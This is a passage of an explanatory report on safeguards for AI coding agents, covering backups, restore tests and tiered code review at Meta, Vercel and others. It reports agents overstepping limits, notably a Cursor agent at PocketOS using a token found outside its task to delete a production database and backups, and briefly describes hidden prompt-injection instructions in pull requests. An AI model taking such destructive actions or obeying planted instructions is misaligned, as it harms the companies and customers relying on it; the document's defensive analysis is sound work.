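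The rarer the fault the team wants to find, the longer the trial has to run. If a fault affects one transaction in 100,000 and the company handles 50,000 a day, the team has a 63% chance of seeing it within two days and a 97% chance within a week. More volume doesn't help with code that runs only at the end of the year. To test that code, the team can replay old transactions through the new version, including a year end, a change in tax rates and a batch of disputed payments. If the new code is supposed to behave differently, the team should list the expected differences beforehand. An accountant should look into any other differences, because the old version may be the one that is wrong.

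Live posting logic, the code that decides which accounts to debit and credit and when, comes last. A company can begin with a type of transaction that is small and easy to reverse, such as promotional credit, and reconcile it every day. If it issues 2,000 credits a day at $5 each, a fault that doubles all of them adds $10,000 of false credit before the next daily check, compared with $300,000 if the check were monthly. The accountant still decides the policy and a second engineer still approves the code, even if formal proof eventually replaces tests, because a proof can show that code follows a rule but not that the rule is correct accounting. The agent should not have permission to post entries or to edit the reconciliation program that checks them.

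## Work on backups

Accountants check a ledger at least once a month, but nobody has to check a backup until the original data is gone, so a broken backup can go unnoticed until then.

In 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a site where companies store their code, accidentally deleted about 300 gigabytes from its main database. Voss recounts that the main off-site backup was a script that had silently stopped working, and that the other backups also failed. The team restored the site from a snapshot that someone had taken for unrelated work about six hours before the deletion. Copying it took 18 hours, and users permanently lost what they had added between the snapshot and the deletion.

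### Losing the data and the backup together

The chance of losing everything is the chance of losing the data multiplied by the chance that the backup then fails. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of losing its database each year, and its backup has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the two failures are independent, the company's chance of losing everything in a given year is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

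If one credential can delete both the database and its backups, their failures are no longer independent, because a single mistake can delete both, as the Terraform command did at DataTalks.Club. When the database is lost this way, the chance of losing the backups too is close to 100%, so the yearly chance of losing everything approaches one in 100.

Most companies can lose data in several ways, and only some of these also destroy the backup. Suppose a tenth of losses do. The chance of losing everything is then

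0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109

or about one in 920. Making the backup system ten times as reliable improves this only to about one in 990, because most of the risk comes from the shared credential. A second backup under the same credential does little better. If the company instead moves its one backup out of that credential's reach, the chance returns to one in 10,000.

### The PocketOS accident

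PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, it lost its production database and backups in nine seconds while a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. Crane, PocketOS's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that works like a disk. The volume was at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

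The agent needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, and Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the production database, which was lost along with the backups.

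The newest backup PocketOS could still restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Published accounts of the recovery disagree. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the accident under 27 April and reports a 30-hour outage with significant data loss. The Guardian's *Claude AI Agent's Confession After Deleting a Firm's Entire Database* (2026) reports that restoring from the old backup took more than two days and left gaps. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), Railway restored the data in about an hour.

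Crane wrote on 25 April that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon. The 30 hours were the time that had passed when he wrote, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that PocketOS got all of it back. PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for up to three days. The recovery itself may have taken only an hour, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says how long it took.

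Railway recovered the data from "disaster backups", which it keeps off-site in case it loses a data centre. These copies survived because neither PocketOS nor its agent could reach them. Abdelwahab says PocketOS's own backups only looked unavailable after the deletion, whereas Crane believed they had been on the deleted volume. Either way, Crane couldn't restore them himself.

Other customers can't count on the same recovery. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted tables inside a database asked Railway to check its disaster backups too. The customer was told that the two cases were very different because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume.

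### Vendor failure or missing backups

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He had given the agent explicit safety rules, Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands, and he was paying for what was then a leading model. He also objects that Railway deleted production data in response to a single command and treated copies as backups even though they were deleted with the original.

The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* replies that PocketOS had neglected ordinary precautions by leaving a powerful token unsecured, relying on one company for both its live system and its recent backups, and apparently no longer making copies elsewhere. Railway had documented, as a known limitation, that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane, quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, compares his position to paying for airbags that turn out not to exist.

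Both sides have a point about the token. Abdelwahab notes that Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but concedes that its design didn't make the right choice obvious. The Daily WTF tried the tokens and found that even the narrowest allowed any action within one environment. So even if Crane had chosen carefully, a token for changing production domains could also have deleted the production database, though he could still have kept it away from the agent.

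The Daily WTF is less convinced by Crane's demand that Railway confirm each deletion. Programs also send these commands and can't answer a confirmation email. Railway chose to delay deletions instead, which gives people time to undo a mistake without interrupting automated work.

The Daily WTF also dismisses the agent's "confession", a list of the safety rules it had broken. A language model asked to explain its actions produces a plausible explanation that may not identify the real cause. An investigation should rely on the logs, which in this case are enough to show serious failures.

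Whoever was more to blame, PocketOS could have limited its losses without any change by either vendor. If it had sent a copy of its data to a second provider every week, it would have had to rebuild at most a week of bookings instead of three months.

### Keeping a copy out of reach

SecureWorld recommends storing backups in a separate account, ideally with a different vendor, so that one misused token can't delete both the data and the backup. This protection fails if the keys to both accounts are on the same laptop, because an agent searching files for a token may find either one. The backup account's keys should therefore never be on a machine where agents run.

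Separate copies also help with failures that don't involve credentials. Jisc, which runs the UK's research network, reports that a technical fault during a storage migration removed part of the online CEDA archive of research data. The archive had copies on tape, so nothing was lost, and the network's capacity helped it restore nearly a petabyte (a million gigabytes) in just over a day.

Write-only access limits what the backup program itself can do. No Longer Set's *Make it Impossible for AI to Delete Your Database Backups* recommends one account that can only add backups and another that can only read them, with a separate pair for each customer. The recommendation comes from a developer who read Crane's post while moving a tax-collection program to Railway with Claude's help. An agent that finds the add-only account's key on a production server can't use it to delete old backups, but it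 may be able to replace one by saving a bad file under the same name, unless the storage service keeps earlier versions.

Copies that nobody can alter close this gap. In the strictest mode of Object Lock, a setting in Amazon's storage service, no user can delete or overwrite a locked file until a set period ends. Even the root user, who has full control of the account, can't shorten that period. No Longer Set warns that the root user can still delete the files by closing the whole account, so no agent should have that login. Snowflake, which sells a similar feature for its own databases, argues that copies governed by the same roles as the live data are not enough as a last resort.

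The lock has to last longer than people take to notice a problem. If a fault corrupts customer records and nobody notices for three weeks, 14 daily backups will all contain the corrupted records. No Longer Set suggests a common schedule that keeps daily copies for two weeks, weekly copies for five weeks, monthly copies for 13 months and yearly copies for seven years, or about 39 copies at any time. The older weekly copies would still have the correct records.

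Delayed deletion gives people time to change their minds. Railway's *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) introduced a 48-hour window for customers to restore a deleted volume from the dashboard. The older command that the PocketOS agent used still deleted volumes immediately. After the accident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) extended the delay to deletions requested by programs, and Railway now delays deleting the backups too.

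A delay works only if somebody notices the deletion in time. PocketOS would have noticed, because its customers couldn't work. But if an agent deletes old backups at six on a Friday evening, nothing stops working, and a 48-hour delay runs out on Sunday before anyone returns to the office. A company should set a longer delay for backups than for live systems, and send an alert whenever anyone schedules a deletion. The delay doesn't apply to tables that an agent deletes inside a database.

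### Restore tests

These measures don't help if the protected copy is useless. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* until 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production company's server had deleted it. TV4 blamed "the human factor" and denied that an agent had acted independently. Landymore (2026) notes in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that TV4's statement doesn't quite rule out AI involvement.

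The agent's role has therefore only been reported, but TV4's programme director confirmed that the production company's backup hadn't worked. The raw footage survived but the edit was lost, so editors have to cut the whole season again. A restore test could have revealed the problem while they still had the original edit.

A backup failure can go unnoticed for as long as the whole interval between tests. If a backup is equally likely to break at any moment, the failure will go unnoticed for half the interval on average, which is 3.5 days with weekly tests and six months with yearly ones.

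Suppose a backup breaks silently once every five years on average, and the company has a 1% chance each year of losing its data for an unrelated reason. The figures in the table are for a case where every test detects a broken backup and engineers repair it the same day.

| Restore test | Average hidden failure | Chance the backup is broken when needed | Yearly chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
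| Weekly | 3.5 days | 0.2% | 1 in 52,000 |
| Monthly | 15 days | 0.8% | 1 in 12,000 |
| Yearly | 6 months | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

The 1% failure rate in the earlier calculation is therefore realistic for this company only if it tests about once a month. Many companies probably test less often. Ubuntu cites early 2026 data from the backup company Acronis showing that only 18% of backup rules were set up for monthly testing, and that 85% of recovery servers had the automatic check for sufficiently recent backups switched off. These figures cover only Acronis's platform, and some of its customers may test in other ways.

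Checking that a backup file exists doesn't show that it can be restored. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, mycal2 describes a failed restore from backups on Railway that left the live database empty. A Railway employee replied that the company had seen a few such reports. Encryption can also make backups unrecoverable. No Longer Set encrypts backups with a key that can't decrypt them and keeps the decryption key in a password vault. This protects customers' data, but if somebody loses the decryption key, the backups can't be restored, even though every backup job still reports success.

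A useful test loads the backup into an empty database and compares the number of rows in each table with production. It also checks the date of the newest record, because even a perfect copy is little help if it is three months old. It measures how long the restore takes, because a company that promises customers it will be back within four hours needs to know if copying the data alone takes 18 hours.

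### What agents can do

Restore tests are repetitive, which may be one reason companies put them off. Agents can do much of the work, including writing the restore script, adding checks as the database changes, and investigating why a test failed. A company that bars agents from all backup work may therefore test less often.

The main risk is an error that affects both the backup and its test. If an agent leaves a table out of the backup script and uses the same list of tables for the test, the test will still pass. The test should take its list from the live database. Engineers can also run the test on a backup that is missing a table, or one that is a month old, and confirm that the test fails.

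Backup tests should run in a disposable account with no connection to production. Because the backup contains real customer data, a fixed program can fetch and decrypt it with read-only access, then show the agent only the row counts and error messages. The account should expire when the test ends, so that the agent never has to delete anything. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error.

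An agent with permission to restore backups may also be able to delete them. On Railway, restoring a volume backup removes any newer backups, and customers can restore only into the same project and environment. If an agent tested last month's backup by restoring it, it could remove this month's. Railway recommends exporting the database separately in case a volume is lost, and a team can also load those exports elsewhere for its tests.

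Agents should not have permission to delete backups or change how long the company keeps them. If an agent shortens the retention period from 90 days to one, the storage system will delete the older copies without a delete command from the agent. Lengthening the period can also be irreversible when the copies are locked. At $23 a month per terabyte, an agent that locked 30 one-terabyte backups for seven years instead of 30 days would commit the company to paying about $58,000. The agent can still propose a new retention period in a pull request, to be applied with a separate credential once an engineer approves it. Most companies rarely change these periods, so the extra approval adds little work.

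## Sorting changes into tiers, and merging some without human review

Most companies change their backup retention so rarely that an engineer can read every proposal. Agents produce other kinds of changes too quickly for engineers to read them all. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that each developer at Meta produced 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, and that agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period.

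Some companies have responded by sorting changes into tiers. Each tier has rules on who or what must approve a change, and changes in the lowest tier can merge without human review.

### What human reviewers catch

Companies that merge some changes without human review usually begin by doubting that the review was achieving much. The web-hosting company Vercel studied its largest codebase before changing anything. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that the average change took 29 hours to merge once ready for review. Reviewers approved more than half of the changes without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Vercel calls this "theater", but a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a reviewer who reads a correct two-line change has nothing to write.

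*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly what reviewers miss. The study used 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and people found the other half later. Ten models reviewed the changes without being told that there was a bug to find. The best, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug within its top five comments 71.9% of the time.

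For every 100 such bugs, human reviewers had caught about 50. The model found 40 of those and 32 of the 50 that reviewers had missed. Using the model alongside the reviewers would have caught 82, and using it alone would have caught 72.

These figures leave out bugs that nobody found. Every change in the test contained a bug, so the results also don't measure how often the model would delay a good change. On two large private codebases at one company, the models' performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, so a reviewer more often needed to know how the rest of the system worked.

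*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agents' code gives no real assurance, because people approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. Yang and colleagues' results don't support going that far, since about ten of every 100 bugs would have got past the model without the human reviewers. People were also better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while the models were better at finding severe bugs. A company that reserves its riskiest changes for human reviewers should therefore have a model review them too.

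### Where companies draw the line

Vercel has a model label each change as high or low risk, following a written list. Meta combines fixed exclusions with a risk score, which is a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause harm. Ona, which sells tools for running coding agents, uses six criteria, which Stark (2026) sets out in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*. North (2026) describes in *Review is the bottleneck now* how Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, had people decide which files in each of its codebases always need a human reviewer.

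| Company | Changes that always go to a person | Changes that may skip human review |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Authentication, payments, data integrity, security, infrastructure | Styling, documentation, tests, refactoring, features that are switched off |
| Meta | Open-source code, code under SOX, changes that need extra reviews | Rewrites by a fixed rule, and other changes that pass a risk score and a model's review |
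| Ona | Database migrations, infrastructure, login and permissions, audit logs, shared message formats, changes of 1,000 lines or more | Anything else that the reviewing agent approves |
| Rewind | Authentication, secrets, encryption, infrastructure, rules on who may approve changes | Anything else that the review grades as low risk |

None of these companies lists infrastructure as safe. Vercel, Ona and Rewind all explicitly require a person to review it, and Meta blocks certain configuration files from automatic review of engineers' changes. The lists support the rule of thumb on code migrations, because Meta gives its lightest treatment to mechanical rewrites. They also support the rule's caution about money, since Vercel holds back payments and Meta holds back the code behind its published accounts. Only Rewind, which is in the backup business, discusses backups. North describes a change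 to a retention policy as irreversible in a way a change to a feature is not.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, requires the owners of a codebase to meet a set of criteria before using AI tools on it, and treats sensitive code more strictly. In 2025, *Tools for Developer Productivity at Coinbase*, by Cesmat and Venkatramani, reported that AI tools had sped up teams working on user interfaces, tests and less sensitive data, but that teams working on cloud infrastructure and the core exchange systems had not gained as much. This finding describes where the tools were useful, not where Coinbase banned them. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so it may no longer hold.

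The companies also disagree about size. Ona sends any change of 1,000 lines or more to a person, and Vercel does the same for changes to 100 or more files. North argues that size is a poor measure of risk, because a 12-line migration can lock a table with 50 million rows and 3,000 tool-regenerated lines may be harmless. Rewind sets a limit of about 10,000 lines because, it says, no reviewer can take in more than that. Yang and colleagues found that models missed more bugs in larger changes, so a size limit makes sense as a guard against unreliable reviews, but a change shouldn't skip human review just because it is small.

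### How Meta's RADAR works

Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), handles up to 25,000 changes a day. Adams and colleagues describe the steps that an automated change goes through:

1. RADAR identifies the source of the change. If a conventional program made it by a fixed rule, and engineers have already approved that program, the change skips the model's review and the risk score. If a model wrote the change, it goes through the individual checks below.
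2. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code under SOX and changes that need additional reviews.
3. RADAR checks the track record of the instructions behind the change. Many of Meta's agents work from "runbooks", prepared prompts for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have caused no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers. It must also have produced a minimum number of merged changes.
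4. A machine-learning model gives the change a risk score. Trusted runbooks qualify if the score falls in the safest 50% of changes, and other automated sources if it falls in the safest 20%.
5. A language model reads the code. It must recognise every part of the change as a safe type, such as added logging, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten. If it detects any sign of risk, such as a logic error, the change goes to a person.
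6. Daily caps limit each runbook to between 10 and 2,000 changes, depending on its record.
7. The approved change waits before it merges, so that a person can still reject it.

RADAR tracks results by runbook rather than by type of work. If two runbooks make the same edits but engineers keep reverting the changes from one, RADAR can block that one and let the other continue. Meta also permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents, as well as any whose names contain words such as "test", so that agents don't change tests without a person seeing it.

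The caps matter because agents repeat their mistakes. If a fault takes three days to show up, a runbook capped at ten changes a day can spread it to 30 changes, while one capped at 2,000 can spread it to 6,000. A long clean record justifies a higher cap, but the first repeated mistake will then affect many more changes.

Engineers' own changes follow a stricter version of the process. By default, only the safest 5% qualify, and the author must have enough experience and belong to a team that responds to incidents. A change that passes can merge immediately, and a human reviews it afterwards. If it also passes further checks, it needs no human review.

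### What a risk score can and can't do

Meta first used its risk score during code freezes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes a system in which a change that scored above the limit couldn't merge until the freeze ended, unless the developer made it less risky or a manager accepted a reason for an exception. Other changes could go ahead.

Adams and colleagues illustrate the score's accuracy with a setting that flags 10% of all changes, including 60% of the ones that cause incidents. A flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. But the other 40% of incident-causing changes would go unflagged, which is why Meta doesn't rely on the score alone.

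Amazon's Prime Video has tested a similar model, so that safe changes could continue during live events instead of all changes stopping. According to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), about 5% of the service's changes had historically caused incidents. In a test, the model caught 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of those it flagged were risky. If it did equally well on 10,000 changes, 500 of them risky, it would flag about 425 and miss 106 risky ones. About 1.1% of the changes it cleared would be risky, down from 5% of all changes, but 106 incidents could still be too many during a live event.

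A percentile is also relative. If Meta ranks each change against other recent ones, half will always fall in the safest 50%. If a new coding model made every change twice as risky, the ranking would stay the same and RADAR would let through just as many. Meta therefore has to check the limit against actual incidents from time to time.

### RADAR's results

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

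RADAR picks out low-risk changes, so they should cause fewer incidents than other changes, whoever reviews them. Comparing similar low-risk changes with and without a human reviewer would better show the effect of human review, but Meta doesn't report that comparison.

Both rates are also per change reviewed, but RADAR merged only 62% of the changes it reviewed. If all the incidents came from changes that RADAR merged, the incident rate per merged change would be about one thirty-first of the comparison rate, not one fiftieth. On the same assumption, the revert rate would be slightly more than half of its comparison rate.

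Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that the eligibility rules changed during the rollout. Engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident, and some reverts are only precautions. When several changes merge close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a problem. The study covers low- and medium-complexity changes at a company with extensive automated tests and gradual releases, so a company without these can't expect the same results.

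According to a footnote, experts examined all the incidents and judged that none had "been detected by a human reviewer", which apparently means that human review wouldn't have prevented them. If so, their judgment is better evidence for RADAR than the fractions are, but the study doesn't explain how they reached it.

During the rollout, Meta relaxed one of its limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety didn't suffer, but they give revert and incident rates only for all 535,290 changes combined, not for the periods before and after the limit was relaxed. The added changes were riskier by Meta's own score, and a higher revert or incident rate among them might not show in the combined rates.

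The gain in speed is also unclear. The study reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took more than three or four times as long. The study also reports that the time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%, which is at least possible.

### Vercel's three phases

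Vercel tried its system on a codebase that receives more than 400 pull requests a week and contains its marketing site, sign-up process and customer dashboards. In the first phase, a Gemini model labelled each change as high or low risk, but the label had no effect. For about three weeks, Vercel compared the labels with its own judgment and adjusted the instructions. In the second phase, the agent posted its label and reasons on every pull request, and engineers could report mistakes. Low-risk changes received automatic approval only in the third phase.

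Before starting, Vercel decided to stop the experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if rollbacks reached three times their usual rate, or if the engineers turned against it. Setting these conditions in advance was sensible, because a team that has spent months on a system will be tempted to explain away bad results. But the limit on reverts was loose for changes that were supposed to be safe. Engineers could have reverted 34 of the 671 changes that skipped review without reaching it. Vercel also compared the final result for these changes with a stricter limit of 1%.

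Engineers reverted none of the 671 unreviewed changes and two of the 513 low-risk changes that a person reviewed, or 0.39%. These numbers may be too small to show that skipping review was safe, and the two groups may also have differed from the start. Review was optional for low-risk changes, and engineers still got one for 43% of them. They may have asked for a review when they were less sure of a change, which would have made the reviewed group riskier.

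The time saved is clearer. The median low-risk change merged in half an hour without a review and 2.3 hours with one. Large high-risk changes also got their first human review after 9 hours instead of 24.7, because reviewers had fewer other changes to read. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%, but they rubber-stamped 11.9% of them, barely less than the 12.4% before. One rollback during the experiment involved an incident, and the model had labelled that change high risk before a person approved it.

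### Why a classifier needs fixed rules

Vercel's model labels 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk. Vercel's list classifies all such changes as high risk, so the other 7% are mislabeled. If 20 of the 400 weekly pull requests affected data integrity, the model would mislabel about 73 of the 1,040 in a year. Unless another safeguard caught them, these could merge without human review.

A fixed rule can catch many of the changes the model gets wrong. Vercel uses a GitHub feature that names required reviewers for particular files, and its model can't override this. If a rule sends every change in the database migrations folder to an engineer, those changes get reviewed whatever label the model gives them. If such rules covered nine tenths of the changes the model gets wrong, the number that slip through would fall from 73 a year to about seven.

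The remaining seven would mostly be changes in unexpected places. An agent might tidy up a shared rounding function, in a folder with no mention of money, and alter every invoice. The path rule misses this change because the file isn't on the list. Vercel's model might miss it too, because it reads only the changed lines, the title and the description, and defaults to low risk if it finds no evidence of danger in the code. This default is questionable when so many serious bugs can't be seen in the changed lines. A company can reduce the problem by using a program to trace which files its ledger uses and adding those files to the list.

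Fixed rules also help against deliberate attacks. An attacker can hide instructions to the model in a pull request, either in a code comment or in invisible characters. Vercel removes invisible characters, never automatically approves changes from unknown authors, and gives the model no tools, so the most a successful attack can do is get one bad change approved. That could still be serious if the change were to the login system, but hidden instructions can't affect a rule based only on file paths.

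Rewind separates the model's judgment from the decision in another way. More than a dozen specialised reviewers check each change for problems such as locking migrations or data leaking between customers. Ordinary code then turns their findings into a decision. North argues that this lets the company test the decision and explain it to an auditor. The code can't catch a problem that every reviewer misses, so Rewind also uses fixed lists of files.

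### Intercom, Ona and Rewind

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, also splits review among specialised agents, and its system rejects large changes. In one test on old changes, the system flagged a one-line edit to a page's text. The engineers assumed the flag was a mistake until they saw that the new wording contradicted a rule elsewhere in the code. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, agents now drive more than 93% of pull requests in its two main codebases, and just over 19% merge without a human reviewer. A pilot of more than 100 such changes led to no reverts. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 changes reached production without human review.

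Intercom also reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code and 5.39% of human-written ones. For frontend code, the figures were 0.22% and 2.00%. These figures group changes by who wrote them rather than who approved them, so they aren't evidence for automatic approval. If agents drive 93% of changes and only 19% skip human review, people must have approved more than three quarters of the agents' changes. The few changes that engineers still write themselves may also be the hardest or most urgent, which would raise their revert rate.

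Intercom points out that people had approved all the product changes that caused its past outages. This shows that human approval doesn't prevent every outage, but little else, because people approved every change at the time. Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while its deployments doubled. That is encouraging, though the company was also changing much else about how it worked.

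At Ona, the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and the median time from starting a change to deploying it fell by 74%. The company changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time, so not all of the speedup came from the agent. Stark gives no figures for reverts or incidents, so the results don't show whether the process stayed as safe.

Rewind's results cover only two weeks. Its system approved about 40% of pull requests, with no reverts or incidents. When human reviewers also reviewed an approved change, they agreed with the system about 99% of the time, but they could see its verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree. Many of the approved changes were one-line updates to the version number of an internal library that Rewind had already tested. North expects the system to approve a smaller share of pull requests as it takes on more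 varied work.

### What auditors accept

Companies that sell software to other businesses often need a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses their controls over matters such as security. These controls cover how the company approves software changes, and many companies have assumed that SOC 2 therefore requires a second person to review every change.

Vercel disagrees. It concluded with its head of compliance that the standard requires a consistent process for authorising, testing, approving and documenting each change, but not necessarily a human review. By this measure, the new system was an improvement, since 52% of approvals had previously come with no explanation and the model now writes one for every label. Intercom consulted its outside auditor, Schellman, before expanding its system, and says they worked together to confirm that the records met the requirements of SOC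 2 and several other standards.

At Ona, the agent approves the review, but a person must click to merge, and the company treats that click as the approval for SOC 2. Rewind never lets an agent both write and merge a change without a person, because it considers that a breach of separation of duties. North's team also listed 13 ways the system could fail and had the company formally accept the remaining risks.

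Having a person click to merge a change establishes who is responsible, but it isn't a review. Stark reports that Ona's engineers now merge their changes as soon as the agent approves them, while the work is still fresh in their minds. The person clicking is then often the author, and nobody else has read the code. Other companies should copy Ona's rule that replacing the AI model is a material change to the policy and needs a senior manager's approval, because the old model's track record may not apply to the new one.

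None of the four companies has published an auditor's opinion, so all of this comes from the companies' own accounts. A SOC 2 report covers whether a company has suitable controls and follows them, not whether its software works, and it doesn't show what an auditor would accept under SOX.

### Amazon's "controlled friction"

While these companies were removing reviews, Amazon was adding them for its most important retail systems. Its website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, customers saw the wrong delivery times during an outage on 2 March, and Amazon reportedly lost about 120,000 orders. It reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in another outage on 5 March.

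Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, including ordering and payments. According to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report, changes to these systems require approval by two people, a formal record and automated checks against Amazon's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the systems, wrote that the measures would add "controlled friction" to changes.

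AI's role is disputed. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the previous autumn or late summer, and that someone had removed the phrase before the meeting about those incidents (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

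Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the outages. It says only one incident involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It also denies introducing new approval rules, including the senior sign-off, for engineers who use AI. The second denial is consistent with the reset, which applied to particular systems regardless of who or what wrote the change.

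If Amazon's account is right, a tier for AI-written code would have missed the one incident that involved AI, because an engineer made the change. Sorting changes by system avoids this problem and the need to decide how much AI help makes a change "AI-written".

More reviewers might not have prevented the larger outage either. NDTV reports that it followed a change that had skipped the formal documentation and approval process. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of the same Business Insider report, lists bypassed authorisation among the causes of Amazon's incidents more generally. Adding a reviewer doesn't help when a change bypasses review, so the deployment tool has to refuse any change without the required approvals, with a separate and closely watched procedure for emergencies.

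By October, Amazon's senior engineers were advising colleagues to judge AI by its long-term results. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, describes counts of code changes and AI use as deeply flawed measures and warns against making them targets. The same caution applies to the share of changes merged without human review, because a company can easily raise that share by labelling more changes as low risk.

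### Sorting five changes

A team can sort changes into tiers more reliably by asking the four questions about noticing, undoing, reach and independent checks than by looking at each change's subject area. The table applies the questions to five pull requests that an agent might open. The tiers are a judgment for a typical company, not a standard.

| Change | When would people notice a mistake? | Could they undo it? | How far could it reach? | What could check it independently? | Who or what approves it? |
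|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build file: change a compiler setting for one internal tool | Within minutes | Yes, with a revert | One tool | The build and tests | Automatic checks |
| Schema: add an empty column to a busy table | Within minutes | Yes, while the column is empty | Every request that uses the table | A rule against long locks, and a trial on a copy | One engineer at first, then automatic checks |
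| Cloud resource: change the settings of a production database | Within minutes | Not if Terraform replaces the database | Every customer | Terraform's plan | An engineer who has read the plan |
| Ledger: change how refunds treat sales tax | Perhaps weeks later | Only partly | Every refund | An accountant's tests and a parallel run | An accountant and a second engineer |
| Backups: cut retention from 90 days to 30 | Perhaps not until a restore | No, once the old copies are gone | All the data in the backup | A fixed minimum period | Two people, followed by a delay |

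The build file can merge automatically, but a file that controls deployment or handles secrets should have its own path rule. The new column is almost as safe, since existing code ignores it. But if merging the pull request also runs the migration, a long lock would affect customers immediately, so the company should see the lock rule work in practice before it stops asking an engineer to review these changes.

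The company should set the cloud resource's tier after seeing Terraform's plan, because the edit alone doesn't show whether the database will be resized or replaced.

The ledger change shows why an ordinary check may not be independent enough. Suppose a customer returns an item that cost $100 plus $8 in sales tax. The company should reduce its sales by $100 and the tax it owes by $8. If the agent's code reduces sales by the full $108, debits still equal credits, and the $108 that left the bank matches the ledger. But the company still appears to owe the $8. With 1,000 such refunds, it would overpay $8,000 in tax each month, and both checks would still pass.

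A model reviewing the code might not notice either. *The Specification as Quality Gate* tested model reviewers on small functions that broke a rule of their field, for example by charging a flat tax rate where the law sets bands. The reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the errors, depending on the model and how obscure the rule was. Each experiment used only five functions, so the range is rough, but it is wide enough that an accountant who knows the rule needs to review the change.

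The backup change may be the smallest of the five. It edits one line to cut the retention period from 90 days to 30, passes every test and saves money. A classifier that looks for signs of danger in the changed lines could easily label it low risk. A path rule for the retention file would still send the change to a person. A delay before the new period takes effect would also give people time to object before 60 days of old copies disappear.

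Further rules keep dangerous changes out of the lower tiers. A pull request that contains several kinds of change should go in the strictest tier that any of them requires. Otherwise, an agent could bury the retention edit among 50 harmless corrections. The model's label should be able to move a change to a stricter tier than the fixed rules assign, but not to a looser one. Changes to the file that holds those rules belong in the strictest tier too.

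## Testing whether a tier has earned its trust

When a company lets a tier of changes merge without a human reviewer, it is predicting that those changes will rarely do harm. Its evidence is usually a run of changes with no known failures, such as the 671 that Vercel merged without review and never reverted. A record like this can be too short to show that harm is rare, and it can't rule out failures that nobody would have noticed.

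### What a clean record shows

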